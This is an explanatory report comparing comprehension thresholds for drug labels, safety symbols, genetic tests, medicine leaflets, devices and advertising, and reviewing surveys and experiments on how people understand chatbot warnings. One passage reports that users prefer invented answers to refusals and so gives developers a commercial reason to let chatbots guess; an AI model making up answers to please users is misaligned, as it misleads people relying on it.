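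FDA sets a comprehension threshold by asking how much harm a misunderstanding could do, without considering how much good the product does. A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a million women use Opill for a year and 5,000 of them have had breast cancer (a made-up figure). If 16% of those 5,000 take the pill by mistake, matching the share of participants who got the warning wrong, that is 800 women. If the label had just reached 90%, it would be 500. At the 5% rate from the self-selection study, it would be about 250. Meanwhile, if the million women resemble those in ACCESS, the pill would reduce pregnancies from about 380,000 to about 70,000.

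Taking the pill by mistake might make a woman's cancer come back sooner, which most people would consider far worse than an unintended pregnancy. But not all 800 women would be harmed, and the number of pregnancies prevented is hundreds of times larger, so the gap between 84% and 90% can't reverse the conclusion. The gap could matter if most buyers were switching from more reliable methods, such as implants, because then the pill would prevent few pregnancies or even lead to more.

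An automatic rule would probably also lower the thresholds. If one miss could keep a useful drug off the market, companies would push for 75% instead of 90%, and FDA would have reason to agree. Keeping the target high and allowing exceptions at least produces an accurate record of the shortfall.

FDA does not excuse every miss. It cited poor self-selection when it turned down a nonprescription statin, and the misses on Opill led to a better blister pack and box. So a nonbinding threshold still has an effect, because it determines which results the regulator has to explain.

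None of this answers the complaint that there was no stated minimum. FDA could have kept its 90% target and added a floor, such as 80%, below which a company must change the label before selling the drug. Under an 80% floor, two of Opill's primary messages, both about late or missed tablets, would have fallen just short, and the emergency contraception warning would have missed by a wide margin. FDA asked for changes for two of these three anyway. A floor would have made those requests predictable and required a change for the third.

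Flexible thresholds depend on someone other than the company deciding whether to make an exception. HRA Pharma's analysts reviewed the Opill interviews and concluded in a published paper that the label was well understood. An AI developer would be in the same position if it tested its own notice, missed its own threshold and then weighed the benefits of its own product, but it would have no regulator like the FDA to recount the answers.

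### When no label is good enough

Sometimes rewording a label can't solve the problem, because buyers have to know something about themselves that they won't think of while reading. For such drugs, FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets a company add a step that people must complete successfully before they buy or use the drug, to make sure that they choose it correctly, use it correctly, or both.

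FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product* gives a questionnaire as an example of an extra step for buyers. If the answers show that the drug is wrong for someone, that person should talk to a doctor about other options. The front of the package has to warn buyers about the extra step. Each person has to complete it even if a relative has already bought the drug, because the relative's answers don't apply to them. The drug still has to meet the same safety and effectiveness standards as any other drug.

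The results of ACCESS suggest that a questionnaire would catch many mistakes that a label does not. By FDA's count, 67 people wrongly said that Opill was okay for them. Researchers identified these mistakes mainly from the participants' own answers when an interviewer asked about their medical history a few minutes later. A questionnaire would ask the same questions before the purchase. A woman with unexplained bleeding would only have to know that she has it, without having to find the warning and realize that it applied to her.

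A questionnaire also has weaknesses. Someone who is refused can start again and change an answer, which the participants in ACCESS had no reason to do. A questionnaire would not have prevented late or missed tablets, which happen after the purchase. It also makes the product harder to get, when the product's main benefit is easier access, and the people it turns away may have no doctor to go to instead.

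How well this works in practice is still unknown. As of late November 2026, almost two years after FDA issued the rule, the agency's explainer listed no approved drug with such a condition.

An AI developer could try the same approach much more cheaply. A drug company has to build a questionnaire and connect it to a box on a shelf, but a chatbot is already talking with its user. Before answering someone who wants to combine two medicines, it could ask whether they are pregnant or have liver disease, instead of relying on them to remember a notice at the bottom of the screen. The developer would then have to test whether people answer the questions correctly, which is different from testing whether they understand the notice.

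## What thresholds do other fields use?

Nobody has shown that 90% is the right threshold for a drug label, so thresholds in other fields are a useful comparison. People have to understand safety symbols, home genetic tests, medicine leaflets and medical devices without an expert's help. Courts have also had to decide how many people an advertisement may mislead. Fields that set a minimum for understanding usually set it between 80% and 90%. The fields differ much more in how they treat dangerous mistakes and how much evidence they require.

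### Safety symbols

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes the US standard for safety symbols, ANSI Z535.3, as written for people with a wide range of reading skills. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991) takes its criteria from a draft of that standard. It requires at least 85% of answers to be correct and allows no more than 5% to be critical confusions, but it does not explain either number.

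A *critical confusion* is a wrong answer that is the opposite of the intended message or that would lead to dangerous action. Consider a symbol on a drug package that shows a pregnant woman behind a red circle with a slash. It means that pregnant women must not take the drug, but someone could think it means that the drug prevents pregnancy. Suppose testers show two versions of this symbol to 200 people each, with these made-up results:

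| Answer | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Do not take this drug if you are pregnant (correct) | 170 | 170 |
| Don't know, or too vague to score | 26 | 10 |
| This drug prevents pregnancy (critical confusion) | 4 | 20 |

Both versions score 85%, but Version A passes with 2% critical confusions and Version B fails with 10%. The difference matters because a woman who doesn't know what the symbol means can ask a pharmacist, while a woman who thinks the drug is a contraceptive has no reason to ask.

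FDA's thresholds for drug labels count only correct answers, and a limit on critical confusions could have changed some of its results. On the naloxone label, the message to call 911 immediately scored 90.3%, but 44 of 710 participants (6.2%) planned to wait before calling. If those answers counted as critical confusions, the message would fail the 5% limit. Opill's breast cancer warning scored lower, at 84%, but it might have produced fewer critical confusions, because in nearly all the wrong answers FDA published, participants still advised against the pill.

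A small test can't reliably show whether a symbol meets a 5% limit on critical confusions. With 50 participants, a symbol passes with two critical confusions and fails with three. A symbol that 10% of the public dangerously misreads would stay within the limit about one time in nine. Even with no critical confusions, a test needs 72 participants to bring the top of the 95% confidence interval down to 5%.

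The protocol's participants work through a booklet with one symbol on each page, writing down what the symbol means and what they should do about it. For a picture of a hand and gears, the instructions give "gears and hand" and "be careful" as an example of a poor answer. A good answer explains that moving gears could injure the reader, who should keep their hands away. A chatbot tester would have to be just as strict, because many people would probably write "be careful" about "AI can make mistakes."

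The international test method, ISO 9186, uses the same two questions. Participants who have no idea what a symbol means write "Don't know" (ISO, *Graphical symbols*, 2014), while those under the US protocol make their best guess. Guessing probably inflates the count of critical confusions, since some people who would otherwise write "Don't know" will guess the opposite of the right answer. The ISO instruction is therefore better for measuring how many people hold a dangerous belief.

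ISO 9186 sets no threshold. The organization that adopts a symbol decides what score it needs and whether to test it in several countries. If designers cannot find a symbol that people understand on its own, ISO suggests adding explanatory text. According to the US protocol, symbols for radiation, biohazards and lasers are unlikely to reach 85% with the general public, because these hazards are unfamiliar and hard to draw. The idea that a computer program can make up an answer may be just as unfamiliar to many people. If a short notice keeps missing the threshold for that reason, adding an explanation or an example makes more sense than lowering the threshold.

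### Genetic tests sold to consumers

US regulations set a numerical comprehension threshold for some genetic tests that people can order without a doctor. The customer mails in a saliva sample and gets a report about their genes. All the authorized tests listed in FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* come from 23andMe.

The limits of these tests are easy to misunderstand. Each test looks for only some of the genetic variants that can cause a disease, so a customer with a clear result may still be at risk. FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) requires companies to explain this. They must also tell customers that another company's test may give a different result, and that they should not use the report to decide whether to take a medicine. An AI developer might write similar disclosures about its product's limits.

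For carrier tests, which show whether someone could pass a disease on to a child, the threshold is at least 90% for each concept. The concepts are the test's purpose, its results and its limitations. The full rule is in eCFR's *Autosomal recessive carrier screening gene mutation detection system*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. It also covers how the company must run the study:

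- Participants must vary in age and education and have no experience with the test or the company.
- They receive no training and see only what customers will see.
- They have limited time, whereas participants in drug label studies read at their own pace.
- The company must plan for people who don't respond and account for them in the results.

The company must then publish a summary on its website, including the comprehension rate for each concept, how many people finished the study and why it excluded any data. FDA does not review carrier tests before they go on sale, so the company judges its own results, but it didn't choose the threshold and outsiders can see them. An AI developer without a regulator could do the same, ideally with a threshold that someone else sets.

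For tests of cancer risk, FDA's *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025) also requires 90% for each concept, but FDA may accept other criteria "depending on the concept being tested." The concepts include what to do after getting a result. A doctor or genetic counselor has to justify the choice of concepts, to make sure the study covers everything relevant. A similar check might have helped with Opill, whose maker left the message about emergency contraception off its list of primary objectives. However, the rule does not require the doctor or counselor to be independent of the company.

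FDA's *Classification of the Pharmacogenetic Assessment System* (2025), which covers tests of how the body processes drugs, sets no minimum percentage for user comprehension. The company must test every concept that is critical for using the product safely, and FDA decides whether the study is good enough.

The 90% threshold stays the same for more serious diseases. But if a cancer test reports a risk of a life-threatening disease that doctors can do little to prevent or treat, the company has to add an opt-in page. The page explains what the result could mean and recommends talking to a professional first, and the customer then chooses whether to receive the result.

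### Is 90% the same in both places?

A genetic test can meet a 90% comprehension threshold more easily than a drug label can. The rules for genetic tests compare the measured rate with the threshold and don't mention the lower bound. They also define comprehension as "selection of the correct answer," which suggests multiple-choice questions. With four choices per question, the measured rate will be about 90% if 87% of people understand the report and the rest guess at random.

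In 2018, 23andMe asked FDA to clear a report on MUTYH-associated polyposis, an inherited condition that raises the risk of colorectal cancer. Average comprehension rates ranged from 90.7% to 96.1% across concepts, and FDA cleared the report. Under the drug rule, the company would have needed about 7,000 participants to show that a message with a measured rate of 90.7% meets a 90% threshold. An earlier 23andMe study had 694 participants, according to Innolitics' summary of another FDA file, *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia*.

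Actual customers have done worse on a different test. Ostergren (2015) gave sample reports to 1,030 people who had bought genetic tests, and they answered an average of 79.1% of the questions correctly. The average doesn't show how many people understood any one concept, and the reports were not the ones FDA cleared. Still, the results suggest a company's own study may not predict how well people will do on someone else's questions.

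The rates for the polyposis report came from a study of an earlier 23andMe report, on the cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. Reusing the study was reasonable because the key concepts were the same. 23andMe later expanded the BRCA report from 3 variants to 44 without running a comprehension study for the new version. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company instead submitted customer service records and other data it had collected since its cancer reports went on sale. Fewer than 0.1% of the customers who had viewed each report had contacted the company with questions or complaints about the comprehension concepts.

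FDA decided that this evidence was inconclusive, partly because customers may not realize they have misunderstood a report. It cleared the report anyway, reasoning that warnings in several places would help customers interpret their results. This argument is weak because the company had not shown that customers understood those warnings. An AI developer could not learn much from a lack of complaints either, since a user who thinks "mistakes" means typing errors would see no reason to complain.

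FDA also approved a plan that lets 23andMe add more BRCA variants without another review, as long as each one passes accuracy tests that FDA agreed to in advance. A chatbot developer could similarly decide beforehand which model changes require a new comprehension test.

### European medicine leaflets

In the European Union, a leaflet comes with almost every medicine, and drug companies have to consult patients about whether it is clear and easy to use. The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes a method for testing it. The leaflet should let 90% of literate adults find a piece of information, and 90% of those who find it should be able to show that they understand it:

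0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The guideline turns this into a target of 16 out of 20 people. Each question has to reach 16 on its own, though not necessarily with the same 16 people. The company tests the leaflet on about ten people at a time and rewrites it until a group of ten does well. It then tests ten more to see whether the result holds.

Scoring whether people find information separately from whether they understand it shows what to fix. Yang and colleagues tested three leaflets that met EU requirements and report that people found only 75% of the topics but understood about 90% of what they found. Overall, people found and understood about 68% of the topics. A company that saw only this combined figure might rewrite its sentences when the main problem was that people could not find them. A developer whose AI notice is several paragraphs long should therefore also record whether participants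 found the relevant part.

A leaflet can follow an official format and still be unclear. In another study that Yang and colleagues describe, researchers tested the European Commission's model leaflet on 20 people. It reached the target of 16 people on only 3 of 15 key points, while a version based on information design principles reached it on 8. Asking people what they prefer may not show what helps them. In a study of 80 people, participants liked having a section of key points, but it did not help them find or understand information.

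Twenty people are too few to show that 81% of the public would understand a leaflet. If 16 of 20 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A message that only 70% of the public understands would get 16 or more correct answers about a quarter of the time. A good leaflet can also fail by chance. If 90% of the public would answer each of 15 questions correctly and the results were independent, all 15 questions would get at least 16 correct answers about half the time.

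The method is better suited to finding serious problems cheaply, so an AI developer could use it on early drafts of a notice. The developer would then need a larger test that includes people who read poorly, since the European criterion refers only to literate adults.

### Medical devices

The FDA doesn't set a pass rate for medical device usability. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, focuses on why people make mistakes. The company first lists the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if done wrong or skipped, such as entering the dose on an insulin pump. Researchers then watch people use the device in realistic conditions and question them about any mistakes or near misses. They can also ask questions to test whether people understand critical information in the instructions.

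Even with a 95% success rate, the company has to analyze each mistake on a critical task, including one that only one person made. It finds the cause of the mistake, considers how much harm it could cause, and decides whether changing the design or the instructions would reduce the risk. FDA accepts that no device can be free of risk, so the company may argue that further changes are impractical and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

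The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as patients and nurses. It cites a study in which samples of 15 people found 97% of a product's usability problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but some found only 55%.

These figures apply to problems that are fairly common. If 5% of users would make a particular mistake, a group of 15 has about a 54% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% would make it, the chance is 14%. Even if nobody in the group makes the mistake, the result is still consistent with a true rate as high as 22%, so a clean result from 15 people does not prove that a notice is safe.

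The two approaches work well together. A percentage from several hundred interviews shows how common a misunderstanding is, but it can hide a rare one that could kill someone. Examining each serious error reveals these rare misunderstandings and may show how to prevent them. A chatbot developer could set a 90% threshold for its notice and also read every interview in which a participant said they would take two medicines together because the chatbot said it was safe.

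### Advertising

Thresholds in advertising law concern how many people an ad misleads rather than how many understand it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers an ad deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to show that most people were misled, because a significant minority is enough.

In 1973, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that Firestone's advertising of "the Safe Tire" was deceptive. A survey had found that about 15% of tire buyers thought the name meant that every tire was absolutely safe or free from defects, and the court indicated that 10% might also have been enough to support the finding.

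Companies can also sue competitors over misleading advertising under a different law. In two such cases about antacids, another federal appeals court decided in 1994 that 7.5% was too few and in 2002 that 15% was enough. None of these figures is a fixed rule, and courts also consider how well the survey was designed.

The legal percentages are closer to a rate of critical confusion than to a rate of failure, because someone who does not know what an ad means has not been misled by it. So even if misleading 15% of people is illegal, it does not follow that 85% comprehension is enough. Compared with the legal percentages, the 5% limit for safety symbols is two to three times as strict. This makes sense because a company has to meet the symbol standard before using a symbol, while a court has to be convinced that an ad already in use breaks the law.

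The FTC accounts for severity mainly by considering whether a claim matters to consumers, and it presumes that health and safety claims do. It judges an ad aimed at a particular group, such as children or people with a serious illness, by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

AI developers could borrow the use of control groups from these cases. Some people will give a wrong answer whatever an ad says, so survey experts often show a second group a control ad without the disputed claim and subtract that group's error rate. If 20% of people misread the real ad and 8% give the same wrong answer after seeing the control, the disputed claim accounts for 12 percentage points. Testing a chatbot notice against no notice would similarly show how much misunderstanding comes from the wording and how much was already there. Existing misunderstandings still matter, but rewording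 a confusing sentence may not remove them.

### The thresholds compared

Drug labels are the clearest case of a required percentage that rises with the harm. The other fields mostly account for severity in other ways, such as limiting critical confusions or examining each serious error.

| Field | Threshold | Sample | Does severity change the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter drug labels (US) | Usually 90% for each primary message, compared with the lower bound | Usually 300–600, about a third with limited literacy | Yes |
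| Safety symbols (draft of ANSI Z535.3) | At least 85% correct and at most 5% critical confusions | General public, including older people and industrial workers | No, but critical confusions have their own limit |
| Safety symbols (ISO 9186) | None. The organization adopting the symbol sets it | Researchers record age, sex and education | Up to that organization |
| Genetic carrier tests (US) | 90% for each concept | Varied in age and education, new to the test | No |
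| Genetic tests for cancer risk (US) | 90% for each concept, with exceptions possible | Varied in age and education, new to the test | Not directly. Some diseases require an opt-in page |
| Genetic tests for drug processing (US) | No percentage. FDA judges the study | Varied in age and education, new to the test | No number to change |
| Medicine leaflets (EU) | 16 of 20 people for each question (90% find it, 90% of those understand it) | 20 literate adults, in rounds of ten | No |
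| Medical devices (US) | No pass rate. The company analyzes each serious error | At least 15 from each group of users | No number to change, but severity decides which tasks are critical |
| Advertising (US) | Misleading about 10–15% of people can be enough for deception | Survey of likely buyers | No fixed rule |

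## What do people misunderstand about AI products, and do warnings correct it?

What users believe before they read a chatbot notice partly determines how hard it is to reach a 90% threshold. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Surveys suggest that most people know chatbots make mistakes, but far fewer know how chatbots produce answers, and many don't know that a chatbot can make an answer up.

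### What people think a chatbot does

The closest thing to a public comprehension test is a poll of 2,301 US adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. They published the data, which Mishra (2026) analyzed in *How do people think AI works?* One question was what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt.

| Answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
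| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on what a person in the background writes | 6% |

Random guessing would have got this right 25% of the time, so 28% is a poor score. But people weren't guessing at random, since seven times as many chose the database as chose the hidden person. Someone who believes a chatbot looks up answers in a database will probably expect it to find the right answer or nothing, as a library catalog does, and not to make up a fluent answer.

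The question is already becoming outdated because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. "Looking up" is therefore partly true of them, although the model still writes the answer and can get it wrong. A developer who reused the question would have to decide again which answer counts as correct.

The poll also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. While 51% knew that it means making things up, 21% thought the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18% thought it was overwhelmed by too many questions. Using chatbots didn't seem to help, as 49% of users got this right, compared with 52% of non-users. Among regular users, 27% knew what a chatbot does when it answers. These gaps could be due to chance, since the margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups.

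A different question gave a much lower figure. The public relations firm Bospar described an AI system confidently giving an incorrect answer and asked 1,021 US adults what kind of error this was. *Bospar survey finds Americans confused about AI & brands* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 23% called it a hallucination, and 26% blamed bad data sources. A person who blames bad data still knows that the answer is false and may be just as careful with it. Both polls partly test vocabulary. So does a YouGov (2026) question about what "LLM" (large language model) stands for, which 34% of Americans and 41% of daily AI users knew, though people can use a chatbot safely without knowing it.

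### Knowing that mistakes happen

People seem better informed when survey questions avoid jargon. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public service advertising. When asked how often generative AI makes mistakes, 70% said sometimes, often or very often, and 20% said rarely or never.

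The survey then listed five kinds of mistake, including getting facts wrong and making up things that don't exist. For each kind, a majority said that it happens at least sometimes. Typos and grammatical errors were also on the list, and 54% thought they happen sometimes or often. Current chatbots rarely make typos, so it is plausible that a user would take "mistakes" to mean misspellings. Such a user may even take clean prose as a sign that the facts are right.

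Most people already agree that chatbots make mistakes, so a notice saying this adds little. They may not know which answers to doubt. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes. But 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, and an invented answer often does neither. Some people never check because they trust the source. One explained that the AI "has access to the entire internet," which is close to the database belief.

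People who check AI answers "at least sometimes" can still leave many unchecked. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 1,501 US adults Morning Consult polled in May 2026 had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. If only half of adults use chatbots, that is about half of users. The comparison is rough because it combines two surveys and because people also see AI answers in search results. Much of this may be harmless, since some answers, such as recipes, don't need checking.

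### How much people trust the answers

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 how much they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots, on a four-point scale from "Not at all" to "Very much." On health, 67% trusted it at least somewhat and 18% very much. On law, elections, climate change and public services, between 63% and 71% trusted it at least somewhat. Each person answered for only two of six topics, so each figure is based on about 670 people. Respondents came from an online panel whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than the general public.

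People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them. Good experiences may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may not use them. Either way, the people who see the notice most often also trust the answers most.

People can trust an AI product without misunderstanding it. Someone who "somewhat" trusts a chatbot on health might be right to, depending on the model and the question, so a tester cannot mark that answer wrong. Other surveys ask people whether they agree with statements about how they treat AI responses. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), for example, includes "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise." Agreeing with that is more worrying, but it still describes a habit, and the person may know that chatbots make things up.

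### Drivers who treat assistance as self-driving

Cars with partial automation can steer and control their speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Their makers have been warning drivers about this for years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that the insurance industry funds, surveyed regular users of three such systems and asked whether they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) gives the shares who said yes:

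| System | Maker | Comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | General Motors | 53% |
| Autopilot | Tesla | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | Nissan | 12% |

Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported that the sample was 600 active users. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the 5% of critical confusions that the US protocol for safety symbols allows. But a driver can understand that the car needs supervision and still feel comfortable not supervising it, and a clearer warning wouldn't change that. The survey can't separate these drivers from those who think the car drives itself.

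The gap between 12% and 53% is hard to explain by the wording of warnings. It may come from who buys each car, how the companies advertise, or what the systems let people do. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on some roads, and a line in the manual may not undo what a driver learns from an hour of driving that way.

IIHS later used a question that does have a right answer. When the driver steers a little, lane-centering stays on in some cars and switches off in others. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, researchers showed owners a video of a driver steering gently to test whether they knew how their own system would respond. The right answer was that lane-centering stays on for Ford and Nissan owners and switches off for Tesla and General Motors owners. An AI developer could show users a recorded chat and ask what their own chatbot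 would do.

More recent surveys of drivers tend to ask about attitudes. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers' most common concern was malfunction and that their comfort with robotaxis had declined. Worry about malfunctions doesn't show whether a driver knows when to take the wheel.

### Which of these questions test comprehension?

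A comprehension question needs an answer that the tester can mark as right or wrong, and the answer should affect what the person does next. Few of the survey questions meet both conditions.

| Question | People asked | Would it work in a comprehension test? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AI doing when it responds? (Mishra) | 2,301 US adults | Yes, with "I don't know" as a choice and an explanation of each answer |
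| What does it mean for an AI to hallucinate? (Mishra) | 2,301 US adults | Only if the notice uses the word |
| What do you call a confident wrong answer? (Lagonsin) | 1,021 US adults | No. It tests a term |
| How often does AI make each kind of mistake? (Kelley and colleagues) | 1,503 US adults | Partly. "Never" is wrong, but nobody can mark "sometimes" against "often" |
| How much do you trust its accuracy? (Enock and Margetts) | 2,002 UK adults | No. It has no right answer |
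| Did you act on an answer without checking? (Washington AI Network) | 1,501 US adults | No. It asks about behavior |
| Are you comfortable treating the car as self-driving? (IIHS) | 600 users | No. It mixes belief with willingness to take a risk |
| Does your car keep steering support on in this video? (IIHS) | Owners of four makes | Yes |

Even the good questions measured what people already believed, because respondents had not seen a notice first. Their answers provide only a baseline, like those of control groups in advertising cases.

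### An experiment with longer warnings

Zhou and colleagues came close to measuring what a notice adds to that baseline. They randomly assigned 500 participants to five groups. A comparison group of 116 people saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards. Each card described one risk and gave an example of a bad chatbot answer and a note on what was wrong with it. They had to say how important each risk was and whether they had known about it.

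Two of the four sets of cards covered the general risks of language models, and the other two covered risks specific to health. One set in each pair opened with extra cards on how the models work, explaining for example that they produce text by probability and often can't trace it to a source.

Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with answers the researchers had taken from ChatGPT in January 2026. Finally, participants rated 11 statements about trusting AI with their health, such as one about feeling comfortable acting on its information, and answered one question about how confident they were "in deciding when and whether to use LLMs" for health.

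On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who had seen cards. Researchers usually report such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

*d* = (2.73 − 3.13) ÷ 0.9 ≈ −0.45

At that size, about two thirds of the comparison group trusted chatbots more than the average person who saw the cards did. The 95% confidence interval is −0.66 to −0.24, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance but could be modest.

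| Comparison | Effect on trust (*d*) | Effect on confidence about when to rely on AI (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the standard notice | −0.45 | −0.14 (could be chance) |
| Health risks, compared with general risks | −0.26 | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| With an explanation of how models work, compared with none | −0.21 (borderline) | −0.06 (could be chance) |

The researchers expected the cards to raise confidence, but the cards did not. Both groups were already fairly confident, at 3.97 without cards and 3.85 with them. In written comments, participants often said they would be more careful and verify important things, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

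The effects also depended on the task. Participants rated how comfortable they were using a chatbot and using an ordinary web search for each of five purposes. The cards moved people toward search for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. They changed almost nothing for emotional companionship, the only purpose for which people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had seen cards. People who want company may not be worried about factual mistakes.

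### Who learned something from the cards?

Zhou and colleagues measured what people already knew with two questions from GLAT, the test of AI literacy. In the comparison group, the lowest scorers trusted chatbots most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among the lowest scorers, which brought their trust closer to that of people who knew more. Only high scorers became more confident after reading the cards, while people who don't much enjoy thinking through complicated problems became less confident.

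The result for confidence is the best supported of these. The researchers tested ten such combinations and found three significant links, but one or two of ten tests can look significant by chance. The link between AI knowledge and confidence (*p* = 0.001) remains significant after a correction for ten tests, while the other two (*p* = 0.033 and 0.019) do not. A score out of two is also a crude measure of knowledge.

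A warning shouldn't necessarily raise everyone's confidence. If someone is sure of their judgment because they think a chatbot looks answers up, losing some of that confidence is probably an improvement. The study didn't check whether anyone's decisions were right, so it doesn't show whether the loss helped. Less trust isn't always better, either. People who moved from the chatbot to a web search may have found a reliable source, such as a hospital's website, or a less reliable one, such as a forum.

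The experiment also lacked a control group that saw no notice. It shows that cards lower trust more than "AI can make mistakes" does, but not whether that warning has any effect.

Nobody asked participants what the cards meant, either, and the comments suggest that some misunderstood them. One person saw an example in which a chatbot mentioned the user's age and decided that it was "collecting data unknowingly." Another took an example about privacy to show that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Both presumably trusted chatbots less afterwards, which would count as success in a study of trust, but in a comprehension study they would have failed and the researchers would have reworded the cards. Zhou and colleagues kept the wording of their academic sources to avoid adding a slant of their own, and acknowledge that it may be hard for people without a technical background.

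### Do warnings change what people do?

A few experiments have measured behavior. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, built a small market of AI systems. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either made a judgment themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or handed it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Some participants learned nothing about the systems, others saw each system's accuracy score, and one group saw both its accuracy and the quality of its data, which together made up its true quality.

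Without information about the systems, people relied on AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. Showing the accuracy score helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they used AI. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

Participants given full disclosure avoided the bad systems but underused the good ones. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating. The researchers tried full disclosure only in the market with the most bad systems, so the experiment doesn't show how it would work in other markets. Still, many participants did not act on the facts they were given, perhaps because they disliked the risk or preferred their own judgment.

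The accuracy score helped because it differed from one system to the next, which the standard chatbot notice does not.

Short videos can also affect how people see and use language models. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed people a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In two studies, of 470 and 604 people, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In the second study, people also looked up facts with the help of AI answers, and those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This improvement is narrow because an invented answer can be consistent.

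A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer, or decline to give one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 responses each, a mixture of correct answers, invented ones and (for most participants) refusals. People rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they could partly tell the difference, but they were more satisfied with an invented answer than with a refusal. Seeing a system sometimes refuse didn't lead them to rate its other answers as more accurate.

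This gives developers a commercial reason to let their models guess. It is also a reason to be wary of testing notices by asking people what they like. Kelley and colleagues had people highlight the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5 favorable marks for each unfavorable one, while "Verify the results" got 4. The researchers advise companies to give users something to do, which seems right. But they also advise companies to tell users that AI is constantly improving, because people liked reading that. That message could easily make people check less, and the survey didn't test whether it does. Google, which employs three of the five researchers, has an interest in the answer.

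Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Better ratings on the label raised people's trust and their intention to use the product. Products without a label scored about the same as those with a middling rating, so people seem to assume that an unlabeled product is average. A company whose product is worse than average would therefore gain by leaving the label off.

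### Clear messages that people over-read

A notice can be easy to understand and still mislead. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested four common ways of explaining how a simple predictive model reaches its decisions. The 200 participants judged statements about what each explanation told them and statements about what it left open.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant would have been accepted with an income $5,000 higher. The explanation identifies one change that would have worked. Many people would also conclude that income is the most important factor, which the explanation doesn't show.

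The two explanations that people understood best, a ranking of the factors and a picture of the model's decision boundary, were also the ones they over-read most. People who over-read were more confident than those who noticed what was missing. The study tested explanations of small models rather than notices about chatbots, but the same thing could happen with a notice. For example, nearly everyone might understand a clear notice that a chatbot can get drug doses wrong, but some might conclude that it is reliable about drug interactions because the notice doesn't mention them.

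A test that scores only the message about doses would not show whether people assume that uses the notice leaves out are safe. It would also need a question about a case the notice does not cover, with "the notice doesn't say" as the correct answer. This matters most for developers who warn about only a few dangerous uses, since people may take any use left out to be safe.

### Seeing the same notice every day

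Habituation means gradually responding less to something that keeps happening without consequence, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. A shopper may read a drug label a few times a year, but someone who sends a chatbot ten messages a day sees its notice more than 3,600 times a year, nearly always next to an answer that causes no trouble.

Ignoring such a notice is partly reasonable. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and the notice appears under all of them. After reading it, the user still has no better guess than 5% for the answer on the screen. Now suppose the chatbot shows a warning only when it is unsure, and that it flags half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Of every 1,000 answers, it would flag 25 wrong ones and about 48 right ones:

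25 ÷ (25 + 47.5) ≈ 34%

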